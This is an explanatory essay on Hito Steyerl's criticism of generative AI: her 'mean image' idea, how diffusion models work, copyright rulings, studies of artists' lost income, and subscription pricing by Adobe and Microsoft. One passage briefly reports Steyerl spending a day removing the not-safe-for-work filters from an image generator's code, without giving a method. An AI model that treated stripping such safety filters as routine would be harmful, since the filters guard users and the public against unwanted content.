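# Hito Steyerl on generative AI, artists and the tech industry

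## Who Steyerl is and what she means by a "mean image"

Hito Steyerl, born in Munich in 1966, is a German filmmaker, artist and writer. Her films, lectures and essays deal with how images circulate and who controls them. Since 2022 she has asked the same questions about image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, which make pictures from written requests. She studied film in Tokyo and Munich to become a documentary filmmaker, but the industry crashed, and she told Ramos in *Hito Steyerl*, an interview for the magazine Electra, that she landed in the art world "by coincidence, or by mistake". Her essay "In Defense of the Poor Image" (2009) defended the low-quality copies through which films long absent from cinemas and television resurfaced online. In 2017 the magazine ArtReview ranked her the most influential person in contemporary art. She is now professor of Current Digital Media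 at the Academy of Fine Arts in Munich.

Steyerl uses the generative AI tools she criticises. Somaini (2026), in *3 Questions for Hito Steyerl*, lists nine of her works that deal with AI, from *The City of Broken Windows* (2018) to *The Island* (2025). For the earlier ones she used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces pictures while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. She told Yalcinkaya (2025), in *Hito Steyerl*, that a GAN generated all of a 2019 film except one documentary scene, a fascist march in Germany. With GANs she could choose the training data, meaning the pictures, captions and texts from which a model learns its patterns. The commercial models that followed gave her few settings and no choice of training data. By 2024, according to Steyerl and Greven, in *Sehr grobe Instrumente* ("very coarse instruments"), she rarely used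 them unless she needed ugly, ungainly pictures. In 2026 she was building her own image generator, Lossy, from openly licensed and public-domain material.

### Her statements in order

What Steyerl thinks about AI has shifted with the technology, so the dates matter.

- **Autumn/winter 2022, magazine conversation.** Fact's *Hito Steyerl & Lawrence Lek* (2022) paired her with a London artist who works in simulation and virtual reality. Fact put the text online only on 24 November 2023, and readers can easily mistake it for a comment on the models of that year.
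- **2 March 2023, podcast.** She spoke on The Art Angle, in the episode Artnet News' *Hito Steyerl on Why the Metaverse Has Already Failed* (2023). An edited text of the interview exists under the name of its interviewer, Brown, in *Hito Steyerl on Why NFTs and AI Image Generators*.
- **2023, essay.** Steyerl published "Mean Images" in the journal New Left Review.
- **September 2024, interview and stage talk.** The conversation with Greven appeared in the German cultural-policy paper Politik & Kultur. On 7 September Steyerl and Coppens (2024), in *AI in Creativity and Critique*, held a half-hour public chat at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz.
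- **2025, book.** *Medium Hot: Images in the Age of Heat* came out with Verso. Apollo's *Can art survive the AI juggernaut?*, a review, counts ten essays, capped by a piece written with the language model GPT-3.
- **July 2025, two interviews on the book.** Bauman (2025), in *Hito Steyerl on How It Uses Us*, questioned her for the digital-art publication Le Random on 21 July. Yalcinkaya's interview followed in the art magazine Spike on 25 July.
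- **17 September 2025, online talk.** gnration's *ai cultural sabotage #3* (2025) announced her as a guest in a series of critics who dispute that AI is inevitable.
- **2026, magazine interviews.** Ramos's conversation for Electra carries no date online but treats *Medium Hot* as new. Shimon, in *Hito Steyerl*, spoke to her for the spring/summer issue of Autre, partly about her essay on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI.
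- **18 May 2026, conference talk.** Steyerl, Hao and Parbey (2026), in *Friction*, appeared at re:publica in Berlin: a talk by Steyerl, then a conversation with Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*. The conference's page includes a video.
- **June 2026, interview and symposium.** Somaini's interview appeared on 10 June at the Schirn, a museum in Frankfurt. A day later she spoke at its symposium on AI propaganda, Schirn's *AI Politics* (2026).
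- **7 November 2026, newspaper interview.** Jung (2026), in *Hito Steyerl*, interviewed her with Katrin Gottschalk for the Berlin daily taz. Their first question concerned existential risk: a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

The 2023 essay is where she worked out the vocabulary she still uses, and its argument depends on how an image generator works.

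### How an image generator makes a picture

Developers first need pictures with captions, in very large numbers. They get them by scraping, which means copying material from the internet automatically and in bulk, usually without asking its makers. LAION-5B, the open dataset behind Stable Diffusion, covers 5.8 billion images with their captions. (LAION, the group that compiled it, distributes web addresses and captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures.) Most current generators are diffusion models, and their training runs roughly like this:

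1. The software takes a captioned picture and adds random noise to it, like the snow on an old television. Sometimes it adds a little, sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains visible.
2. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and outputs an estimate of the noise.
3. The software compares this estimate with the noise it really added, and adjusts the network's parameters so as to shrink the squared error.
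4. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and the user's request. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times, until the picture is clean. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing power. The same request with different starting noise produces a different picture.

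This process doesn't require a camera to have been in front of the thing depicted, so Steyerl calls the result a statistical rendering. A photograph records light that came off an object, whereas a rendering shows what is probable in the training data. In her phrase, such pictures "replace likenesses with likelinesses". She repeated the point to Greven in 2024, saying that AI does not really produce images, only data visualisations, and that nobody should expect them to reproduce reality. Her description of the mechanism is accurate. The photographs in the training data did record real light, but the connection between any one of them and the finished picture is gone, or at least nobody looking at the picture can trace it.

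### An image of Hito Steyerl

Steyerl found photographs of herself in LAION-5B using Have I Been Trained?, a search engine built by the artists Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon that lets anyone look through the dataset. She then asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl" and printed the photographs and the rendering in the essay as a before and after, remarking that she would not recommend the treatment. The woman in the rendering has a face of indeterminate age, and the image is unflattering to the point of being demeaning.

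She thinks the model removed the "noise of reality" from her photographs and kept a social signal. The picture, she writes, approximates "how society, through a filter of average internet garbage, sees me". She doesn't call the algorithm a black box, as critics usually do, because Stable Diffusion's code is public, and she proposes "white box" or "social filter" instead. In the 2022 conversation with Lek, "social filter" had meant particular lines of software. She described spending a whole day trying to strip the not-safe-for-work filters out of an image generator's code, and compared such filters to the superego censoring the unconscious. A year later she applied the term to the entire model.

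Steyerl calls the picture a "mean image", using every sense of the word. "Mean" is the statistical norm, but it also means shabby or of low origin, stingy, and nasty. She also hears "meaning" in it, and "means" in the sense of money and instruments. This last sense takes her from how the pictures look to the means of production, that is, who owns the models and who does the badly paid work of labelling and filtering their data. The English word links the common, the lower-class, the mediocre and the spiteful, and Steyerl thinks that image generators pick up the same associations from captions and pictures and store them as numbers. If she is right, the unkindness of her portrait is a predictable result of the data.

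Other researchers use the term "mean image" in *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026), which proposes a very small image generator. The design replaces scraped pictures with ones that participants submit, on the grounds that scraped data is a large part of what makes the images mean.

The portrait is thin evidence for her reading of it, because it is a single picture and different starting noise would have produced a different face. Early versions of Stable Diffusion also deformed faces of every kind, so the result may owe more to a weak model than to an unkind public. To show that the model skews her likeness in a particular direction, someone would have to generate a few hundred pictures from her name and compare them with the photographs and with pictures generated from other names. A lesser problem is that the search engine covers all of LAION-5B,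 while Stable Diffusion's developers trained on filtered portions of it. The model therefore probably, though not certainly, learned from a photograph that the search engine finds.

### Galton's composites

Steyerl compares these renderings with the composite portraits that Francis Galton made in the 1880s. Galton was a British statistician and a founder of eugenics, the programme of "improving" populations by controlling who has children. He photographed a series of faces onto a single plate, giving each a fraction of the full exposure, so that shared features came out strongly and individual ones blurred. He used this method to make portraits of supposed types, including "Jewish", "tubercular" and "criminal". Some eugenicists later advocated sterilisation, segregation or extermination for types they considered unfit, and Steyerl observes that the composites often turned out to be mugshots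 of categories that were supposed to disappear.

Her modern parallel also involves her own face. In 2016 her name turned up in MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of 10 million pictures of 100,000 people for facial recognition research. Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset meant to correct the poor performance of facial recognition on non-white faces, took pictures from this collection. It used scores inferred by Face++, a commercial recognition service, to sort people into four groups: Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African. Steyerl reproduces pictures from this work that are ghostly blurs, one type for each group. She calls them a vertical group photo, with people stacked on top of one another instead of side by side.

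The comparison with Galton is nearly exact for those blurs, since both sort people into categories and then superimpose the faces. It is looser for Stable Diffusion, which did not superimpose photographs to make its portrait of Steyerl and did not produce a blur. But the argument about presentation still applies. Readers can see that a graph or a bell curve is an abstraction, and they know to ask how someone made it. A composite portrait gives the abstraction a face, so a category looks like something one could meet in the street. Steyerl argues that image generators extend Galton's trick from faces to actions, objects and relations. Her argument does not depend on the eugenic origins of statistics, and she grants that the science has moved on since its founders.

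### Is the picture an average?

Steyerl writes that renderings "converge around the average, the median", and in 2024 she told Greven that AI produces average values. Taken literally, this is wrong. A diffusion model samples from a learned distribution, so it produces one of the many pictures that its training has made probable for a given request.

A one-pixel example shows the difference. Suppose the training data consists of single-pixel pictures, half black (−1) and half white (+1). Their arithmetic mean is 0, a grey that occurs nowhere in the data. Partway through the process, the program has a noisy value *x* = *a*·*x*₀ + *s*·*ε*, where *x*₀ is the clean pixel, *ε* is standard random noise, and *a* and *s* set the proportions. The estimate of *x*₀ with the smallest expected squared error is then tanh(*ax*/*s*²). Near the start, with *a* = 0.1 and *s*² = 0.99, a noisy value of 0.5 gives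 an estimate of about 0.05, which is practically grey. Near the end, with *a* = 0.9 and *s*² = 0.19, the same value gives about 0.98, which is practically white. A well-trained model run to the end produces black and white about equally often and never produces grey.

The process does involve an average. At the first step, when the program has only noise, the network's best estimate is a mixture of everything that fits the caption, and it would look much like one of Galton's plates. But the program moves only a short way towards that blur before it estimates again, and with every step fewer pictures remain compatible with what is already there. The finished portrait is therefore one sample from the many possible pictures rather than an average of them.

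"Typical" is a better word than "average", and most of Steyerl's point still holds with it. Image generators do favour typical images more than sampling alone would make them. Most use a technique called guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's estimate with the caption and its estimate without it. The pictures then match the request more closely but vary less. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) documents an extreme form of this in Midjourney, a commercial generator, which returned the same stock motifs, such as a solitary woman before a romantic landscape, for quite dissimilar requests. Style words changed the look of the picture but not the motif, while a concept the model had learned replaced the motif. Something similar might happen with a name that seldom appears in the training captions, in which case Steyerl's portrait would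 partly show what the model produces when it has little to go on.

The correction also resolves what Steyerl calls a paradox, that renderings supposedly built on means converge on extreme and unattainable bodies, such as anorexic ones. The model samples from pictures that people chose to put online, not from human bodies in general, and Stable Diffusion's developers gave it extra training on pictures that a scoring program had rated attractive. Thin people are common in those pictures, whatever their share of the population. "How society sees me" is therefore also too broad, since the model learned from pictures selected in these two ways.

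Some of the sameness that Steyerl attributes to the model comes from what users ask for. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 3 million prompts, the requests people type into systems such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, along with the resulting pictures. Most prompts dealt with surface aesthetics and asked for conventional imagery; colouring books, fantasy art and Christmas cards were popular.

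## Scraped art and artists' income

However conventional the finished pictures are, companies could not have built the commercial image generators without other people's work. Steyerl put her objection to this most directly in September 2024, in her interview with Greven, and it takes up only a few lines. Greven had offered her the usual defence: artists have always learned from other artists and adapted their styles, so where is the big difference? Her answer, together with remarks from elsewhere in Steyerl and Greven, comes to this:

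1. The data behind the current commercial models is mostly stolen.
2. She doesn't care whether someone steals her work or develops it further, so long as it is a colleague and not a corporation. From colleagues it is a pleasure.
3. No earlier technology has soaked up thousands of years of art history and turned it into models.
4. Companies sell those models back to authors, who get nothing for their copyright.
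5. Some of these authors will also lose work. She names illustrators, web designers, people in advertising and PR, special-effects and 3D specialists and some programmers. Her precedent is translators, a profession she thinks AI has severely reduced over the past decade.

This argument combines two complaints, that artists were not paid for the images used to train generators and that they may lose commissions to those generators. Paying for the images would not bring the commissions back. Adobe trained its Firefly generator mainly on pictures from its own licensed stock library, but an illustrator who loses a book cover commission to Firefly is no better off than one who loses it to Stable Diffusion, which was trained on scraped images.

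The complaint about payment is also too broad. Most art from those thousands of years is out of copyright, so nobody owes a fee for using Rembrandt's paintings, for example. The complaint still applies to the work of living and recently dead artists, which is a large amount because so much of what people post online is recent.

### Is training just learning?

The defence that Greven put to Steyerl is stronger than many artists admit. The software normally keeps only what it has learned from the pictures it trains on, not the pictures themselves. An art student who spends years in museums does something comparable without needing permission, and she may later sell work in a style she learned there, because copyright protects particular pictures, not styles.

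Steyerl can accept all of this. She objects to who takes the work and on what terms, so her objection holds even if training and learning turn out to be the same process. An objection to copying itself would be hard to reconcile with "In Defense of the Poor Image", which defends low-quality copies of films. She doesn't explain why colleagues are different, but the obvious reason is that she can borrow from them in return, which she can't do with a company that charges her for access.

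Many German artists seem to hold a similar view. Greven had asked her about Goldmedia's *KI und bildende Kunst* (2024), a study by a Berlin consultancy for Stiftung Kunstfonds, which funds artists, and Initiative Urheberrecht, which lobbies for authors' rights. Between December 2023 and January 2024, 3,072 visual artists filled in its online questionnaire. Most of the invitations went to members of VG Bild-Kunst, the society that collects royalties for visual artists, and well over half of the respondents were 55 or older. Seventy percent agreed that AI models steal artists' intellectual property. On whether art has always involved copying, so that AI is nothing new, they split evenly, 34% to 33%. But 91% wanted compensation for training, so at least a quarter of the sample must think both that the copying is nothing new and that somebody should pay for it. (Steyerl was one of 20 experts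 interviewed for the study, so its expert chapters are not independent support for her.)

Her distinction is hard to apply in some cases. LAION is a non-profit association, neither a colleague nor a corporation. An illustrator who uses Midjourney for client work is both a colleague and a paying customer. Such cases are not rare, since 42% of the artists in the survey had already used AI in their own work.

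Goldmedia expected image generators to take in about $9.6 billion worldwide in 2028. If companies paid out a tenth of that, split equally among the 5.8 billion pictures in LAION-5B, each picture would earn about 17 cents that year, and an artist with 500 pictures in the dataset would get roughly $83. A different formula would shift money between artists, but it's difficult to find one that would replace a lost commission.

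### What the courts have decided

AI companies also reply that the scraping is legal. In the European Union they rely on exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. In Germany, section 60d of the Copyright Act lets non-commercial researchers copy works for this purpose, and section 44b lets anyone do so, including companies, unless the rights-holder has opted out in machine-readable form. In the United States they rely on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, particularly where the result serves a new purpose. Authors' groups disagree. In *Ich sehe große Gefahren* ("I see great dangers"), Uppenbrink and Haack discuss a legal opinion that AI breaches copyright.

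Robert Kneschke, a Berlin stock photographer, tested the German exceptions by suing LAION, which had downloaded one of his photographs from an agency's website that prohibited automated downloads. He lost in Hamburg in 2024, and on 10 December 2025 the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) that he had lost again. The judges relied on both section 44b and the research exception, according to the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. They found the agency's plain-language prohibition insufficient, heise's *AI Training* reported. The judges allowed a further appeal, and in July 2026 the case was pending at the Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

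The ruling concerns making a dataset and leaves open whether a company may train a commercial generator on it. But section 44b isn't limited to research, so the court's reasoning is unfavorable to artists who haven't opted out in the right format. The research exception is about as close as German law comes to Steyerl's distinction between colleagues and corporations. It protected LAION, but a company trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's dataset.

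In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, over the copying of millions of its pictures. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped its central claim during the trial and admitted it had no evidence of training in the UK. The High Court therefore never ruled on training. On 4 November 2025 it dismissed the remaining copyright claim because, according to CMS, Stable Diffusion did not contain infringing copies of Getty's works. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about watermarks in generated pictures. The judge let Getty appeal on the copyright question, and that appeal was also pending in July 2026, according to Hogan Lovells.

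On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, a Munich court came to nearly the opposite conclusion about texts. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court held that the model contained the lyrics and that this infringed copyright. The judgment was not final when issued. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics almost word for word. Neither decision would do much for an illustrator if a generator imitated their style without reproducing any one drawing.

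The big payment has gone to book authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had downloaded pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026). The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The fair use ruling stands, though Silicon Canals notes that it does not bind other courts.

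So Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. On Alsup's reasoning, a competitor that buys one copy of each book and scans it would owe the author nothing beyond the royalty on that copy. None of these four cases has yet brought any money to people who make pictures.

If legislators required licences for training, the money might still go mostly to companies, because stock agencies, publishers and record labels hold rights in bulk and individual illustrators don't. Getty also sells its own image generator. Strict licensing might protect the largest developers as well as the largest rights-holders, since Anthropic could agree to pay $1.5 billion and stay in business, which no university group or artists' collective could do. The usual answer is a collecting society such as VG Bild-Kunst that pays artists directly. Steyerl has not called for stricter copyright in these interviews.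 In the survey, 86% of artists asked for a share too, and only 15% wanted to ban the use of art for training.

### Lost income

In 2025 Steyerl told Bauman that writing and art first "were deprived of income", and that companies are now partly automating them on the assumption that they are both luxuries and worthless. In 2022 she had also spoken to Fact about "huge cohorts of digital artists living in precarity", but she was discussing crypto and NFTs.

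Visual artists already earned little from their art before image generators arrived. In a 2019 survey by the German artists' association BBK, which Goldmedia cites, 59% of 2,612 respondents earned no more than €5,000 a year from their art. The survey does not show whether that income was falling.

AI's effect on artists' incomes is less certain. In Goldmedia's survey, 56% of respondents expected visual artists to lose sources of income, and 53% thought artists' livelihoods were in danger, but 35% felt threatened themselves and 37% did not. The study also gives a widely quoted forecast that self-employed visual artists in Germany could lose €237 million between 2024 and 2028, with about 10% of their revenue at risk in 2028. For photographers, the figures are €1.4 billion and 40%. The percentages are assumptions used in the calculation. Goldmedia extended each market's 2017–2023 growth to 2028,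 used expert interviews and desk research to estimate the share AI might replace without new legislation, and subtracted that share. Both sponsors have an interest in a large number, and Karin Lingl, the head of Stiftung Kunstfonds, concedes in Lingl and Haack's *Wir brauchen mehr Zahlen und Daten* ("We need more figures and data") that the data are thin and patchy.

Economists have measured losses on freelance platforms. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022. Those who sold design, image editing and art got about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less per month than freelancers in unaffected fields, and a good record did not protect them. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) found that postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% compared with manual-intensive work after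 image generators appeared. Steyerl predicted trouble for these same occupations. The studies cover early, less capable generators, so current losses are probably larger. However, online platforms handle small, standard jobs, and freelancers with regular clients may have fared better.

Her precedent is weaker than she makes it sound. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets in 2025 and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that roughly 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. That is serious harm, but it means that the profession, at least in the United States, grew more slowly, not that it was severely reduced. Job growth is also weak evidence about pay. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 43% of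 translators and 37% of illustrators said that generative AI had reduced the value of their income. Only about 800 members replied, and members with a grievance had more reason to respond.

Artists who show in galleries are also at risk. Anke Schierholz, legal counsel of VG Bild-Kunst, told Goldmedia that AI puts less pressure on fine art than on the services many artists rely on for income, such as illustration, photography and museum tours. A painter may not have to compete with Midjourney for collectors but could still lose the job that pays for her studio. This seems to me the most persuasive version of Steyerl's worry, and the aggregate forecasts don't account for it.

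Steyerl expects the same pressure well beyond art. She told Bauman that machine learning will weaken the position of people who depend on wages, "at least in the medium term", including programmers, accountants, lawyers and drivers. Wages can suffer before anyone is dismissed, because an employer who could automate a job has less reason to give in to the person doing it. In 2026 she told Shimon that office workers whose tasks AI agents take over face "immiseration or retraining as massage therapists."

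Steyerl thinks owners do not share productivity gains voluntarily, so her remedy is for social movements to make them. She takes this view from *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In early industrial Britain, one of the book's main examples, output rose for decades before most workers' wages did. Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that much depends on whether employers use a technology to replace workers or to give them new tasks. Steyerl leaves out this distinction, though it matters for illustrators, who might do better with tools built for them than with tools built for their clients.

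### Public models and Lossy

Steyerl's alternative is public ownership. "Definitely, one should try to have public models", she told Shimon, run cooperatively or as data commons, which are pools of data that a community governs for shared use. She expects problems with these too, "but at least they will be new". When Shimon suggested Wikipedia as an example to follow, she warned him not to overestimate it, saying that paid bots and "spooks" push nationalist narratives there, especially in the smaller states.

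Steyerl and her colleague Völker Möllenhoff are building Lossy, a small, practical attempt at an image generator trained on Creative Commons and public-domain material. Most of that material comes from Spawning, a project of Dryhurst and Herndon, the artists behind Have I Been Trained?. The name Lossy refers to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and to scarcity as a design choice.

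The prototypes build on PixArt-alpha, a diffusion model that uses a transformer, the network design also used in language models. Its developers designed it to be cheap to train, and reported about a tenth of the training time of an early Stable Diffusion. Steyerl told Somaini that "some very simple architectural decisions" save up to 75% of the energy in training and two thirds in making pictures. She and Möllenhoff saved more energy by replacing both proprietary parts and modules trained on other people's data with what she calls pure math processes. Replacing those modules matters for her argument about theft, because a generator trained on clean pictures can still depend on a text-reading module that someone else trained on scraped material.

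She concludes that scale is often unnecessary and that "economic blackmail" drives it. The savings are plausible, but she gives no baseline for them and does not compare picture quality. A generator that used a quarter of the energy but made much worse pictures would be weak evidence that scale is unnecessary. She also mentions quantum-based preprocessing to counter human bias in choosing the training data, though this cannot add pictures that the openly licensed pool lacks.

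Lossy addresses Steyerl's complaint about unpaid material by using only material that requires no payment. Artists therefore earn nothing from it, and a good enough public model would compete with illustrators as a commercial one does. A cooperative could charge its users and distribute the proceeds, but she has not described one. In June 2026, she and Möllenhoff had not yet decided how to train the full version, which will work at a resolution of 1024 pixels. She has not announced a finished model since. She expects its pictures to be abstract, weird and "not photorealistic at all", so it probably poses little threat to illustrators.

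## AI hype, big tech and the art world

Steyerl built Lossy partly to show that people can make pictures without renting a large company's computers. Three years earlier, in her Artnet interview of March 2023, she had explained why companies would want to make that difficult. When Brown asked about the sudden public panic over OpenAI's products, Steyerl compared image generators with NFTs, the tradeable certificates for digital files that boomed in 2021. She said people had learned to use crypto wallets and ledgers, and to speak the jargon, through NFTs. She called image generators "the NFTs of 2022", except that they got people used to cloud computing.

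### The onboarding argument

Steyerl calls image generators onboarding tools because their main use is to draw people into a company's paid infrastructure. In her account, people start by playing with a generator that runs on a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure. Meanwhile, a few companies try to gain a near-monopoly over these services, so that people come to depend on them. The companies then build machine learning into software that people already use, and charge more for it. She gave the example of Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, predicting that nobody would be able to get any edition of its suite without machine learning services "that you have to pay extra rent for". She thought the pictures themselves hardly mattered, calling them sprinklings on "the cake of technological dependency".

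Few forecasts by cultural critics name a company and a way of charging, so this one is worth checking.

| Subscription | Old price | Price with AI | Price with little or no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe's full suite, US, per month | $59.99 | $69.99 | $54.99 |
| Microsoft 365 Personal, UK, per year | £59.99 | £84.99 | £59.99, existing customers only |
| Microsoft 365 Personal, Australia, per year | A$109 | A$159 | A$109, existing customers only |

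Adobe renamed its full suite Creative Cloud Pro in 2025 and added unlimited image generation, plus credits for video and audio. TechSpot's *Adobe will auto-switch paid subscribers to pricier AI plans next month* reported that existing subscribers would move to the more expensive plan automatically. In *Creative Cloud Pro brings new tools and creative controls* (2025), Adobe gave the AI features as one reason for the price. Customers could instead switch to a Standard plan, which has the desktop programs, 25 AI credits a month and weaker mobile and web apps.

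Steyerl was right that both editions of the suite would include AI but wrong that everyone would pay extra, because Standard costs $5 less than the old plan. Earlier that year, photographers had asked to keep their old price in exchange for giving up the AI, and Digital Camera World's *Adobe is raising prices again* suggests that the cheaper plan is based on the same idea. Both plans were still on sale in October 2026, according to Adobe's *Changes to Creative Cloud for individuals plans including students and teachers plans*, although students can get their discount only on Pro. The changes do not currently affect individual customers in Germany, where Steyerl teaches.

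"Rent" is a loaded word for a service that costs Adobe money to run. But Pro subscribers pay the same whether they generate no pictures or thousands, so some pay for a service they don't use.

Microsoft fits the forecast better. It added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions of its 365 suite, which includes Word and Excel, and at renewal moved customers to a more expensive plan unless they opted out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that it also stopped selling the version without Copilot to new customers. The Australian competition regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to court over this in October 2025. Its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that about 2.7 million subscribers could discover the cheaper plan only by starting to cancel. The British regulator,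 the CMA, opened its own investigation in July 2026 and said in *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* that it had made no finding.

Prices changed roughly as Steyerl predicted, but image generators had little to do with it. Microsoft's customers depended on Word and Excel long before DALL-E existed, and Microsoft could rely on automatic renewal. The comparison with NFTs is also weak, because someone who has learned to write prompts for one generator can type them into a competitor's, while years of files and working habits are much harder to move. Nguyen, in *Hito Steyerl’s ‘Medium Hot’*, a review for ArtReview, highlights Steyerl's warning about "proprietary pipelines" that connect creative workers' projects and data to companies such as Adobe and Google. That is a better version of the argument, in which people depend on the software first and the company adds the generator once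 they can't easily leave.

Adobe's latest products show how this could work. In November, Adobe (2026) announced an AI agent that carries out multi-step jobs across Creative Cloud. Two weeks later Petzold (2026), in *Adobe Black Friday 2026 Cuts Creative Cloud Pro to $29.99 a Month*, called the discount a good deal with "a trap built into month thirteen", since it lasts only a year. During that year Pro, the plan with the most AI, costs $25 a month less than the list price of Standard. Introductory discounts are much older than generative AI, but a customer whose agent has organised a year of projects will probably find it harder to leave when the price goes up. However, Adobe also previewed connections that would let customers operate its programs from other companies' agents.

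People can generate images without paying Adobe. When Steyerl spoke to Brown, Stable Diffusion was already an open-weight model, so anyone could download it and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card. Krita, a free painting program, can run it through a free plug-in. Steyerl knew such models existed, because she had spent a day in 2022 removing filters from an image generator's code. In 2025 she told Yalcinkaya that the alternatives to big tech, including open-source tools and public models, are inconvenient, "lack reach" and exist as prototypes.

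That underrates the open image models, which many hobbyists and some studios use. But a designer whose clients send her Photoshop and InDesign files can't switch on her own. Open-weight models are free only because somebody paid to train them, and a company that published one may keep the next to itself. The models also need hardware, and Steyerl complained to Somaini that Nvidia's graphics processors are being "shoved down our throats". Her term "quasi-monopoly" therefore describes office and design software better than image generation, where even Adobe's subscribers can choose between models from Adobe, Google, OpenAI and others.

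### Panic and creativity as free advertising

Steyerl described the panic of early 2023 as "a great PR move by the big corporations", which profit more the more people talk and obsess about AI. In Steyerl and Greven, she likewise called the question of whether AI is creative a diversion, and the debate about it unpaid advertising for developers. She would rather discuss what happens to jobs, energy use and weapons while companies introduce the technology. She also told Yalcinkaya that corporations push a "magical vibe" to sell products that aren't magical at all, though she grants that machine learning, which works by correlation and analogy, has something in common with alchemy.

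Steyerl's claim has some merit, because a newspaper debate about whether a program can be an artist assumes that the program is impressive and gives its developer free publicity. But the claim is hard to test, because she counts both worry and praise as advertising. By that standard, her own book and lectures are advertising too. She also gives no evidence that companies planned the panic rather than merely benefited from it.

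Whether criticism of AI works as publicity for it probably depends on the complaint. Complaining that AI will replace artists implies that the product works, but complaining that a company pirated someone's book doesn't, and that second complaint cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

Creativity also matters to copyright, so it is not only a diversion. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. A publisher that wants exclusive rights in a cover illustration therefore has a reason to hire a person, and how much that person must contribute is partly a question about creativity.

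### Artists and the industry's publicity

Steyerl told Bauman that her issue is "not with artists" but with the structure of the industry and "how it instrumentalizes art for PR". In *Another Bullshit Night in Slop City*, a review of *Medium Hot* for The Baffler, Harrison (2025) compares art to a Trojan horse that brings customers to the technology, with artists promoting tools that may make them redundant.

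A photograph of a climate protest at New York's Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) has stayed with Steyerl as a picture of the art world's embrace of AI. The activists protested in front of a huge LED screen in the lobby, which the Turkish-American artist Refik Anadol had filled with shifting forms generated by a model he had trained on the museum's collection. Steyerl told Shimon that sixteen of the activists were arrested. In the photograph, they seemed to her to form "a human power cord" to the screen.

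It's a good image for her view that AI runs on people, but poor evidence that the industry uses art for publicity. By her own account, the protesters were condemning the fossil-fuel ties of the museum's board chair, not Anadol or the AI industry. A better example is from November 2024, when some of the artists OpenAI had invited to test Sora, its video generator, leaked access to it and accused the company in an open letter of using them for PR.

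Anadol can also defend his approach by pointing to *Winds of Yawanawa* (2023), for which he worked with the Yawanawa people of Brazil to make 1,000 AI-generated NFTs from rainforest data and drawings by Yawanawa artists. *Value in, garbage out* (Lossin, 2025), a critical essay on AI art, quotes the project's aim to "protect the Amazonian rainforest" by supporting Indigenous models of environmental protection. The Yawanawa took part as collaborators, while the artists whose pictures are in LAION-5B were never asked, though one can doubt that NFTs are a sensible way to protect a forest.

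Bauman, who edits Le Random, made a broader case for these tools while interviewing Steyerl. He asked whether today's anxieties echo artists' suspicion of the computer in the late 1960s. Steyerl replied that the climate crisis "was not part of the situation in the 60s", and also raised concerns about surveillance, militarisation and automation. Bauman also admires artists such as Anna Ridler, Sofia Crespo and Lauren Lee McCarthy, who work slowly and often build their own datasets and train their own models. Steyerl called what artists do with machine learning "usually fine and often very interesting", and she works with it herself.

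In the interview with Yalcinkaya, published four days later, she was stricter. "Artists have successfully used toilets before, so why not large language models?" she said, presumably referring to Marcel Duchamp's urinal. But for now she would accept only critical work that goes against the hype, the arms race and authoritarian uses.

Critical work can have an effect. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen launched ImageNet Roulette, a website where people uploaded portraits and saw how a model labelled them. The model had been trained on ImageNet, a dataset of 14 million scraped photographs, and its labels included "slut" and "Jihadist". According to Harrison, ImageNet's researchers then removed more than half of the 1.2 million pictures in the dataset's "people" category. He is still gloomy about the result, because other models had already been trained on the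 data and another dataset, LAION-5B, is about 400 times larger than ImageNet.

Steyerl's exception is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with her view of publicity, because a museum that shows critical AI art also shows visitors what the models can do. In Electra, she proposed a more radical idea to Ramos, an "inoperative" artwork that doesn't do the work expected of it and produces no profit or effect.

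### From "crappy" to "very competent"

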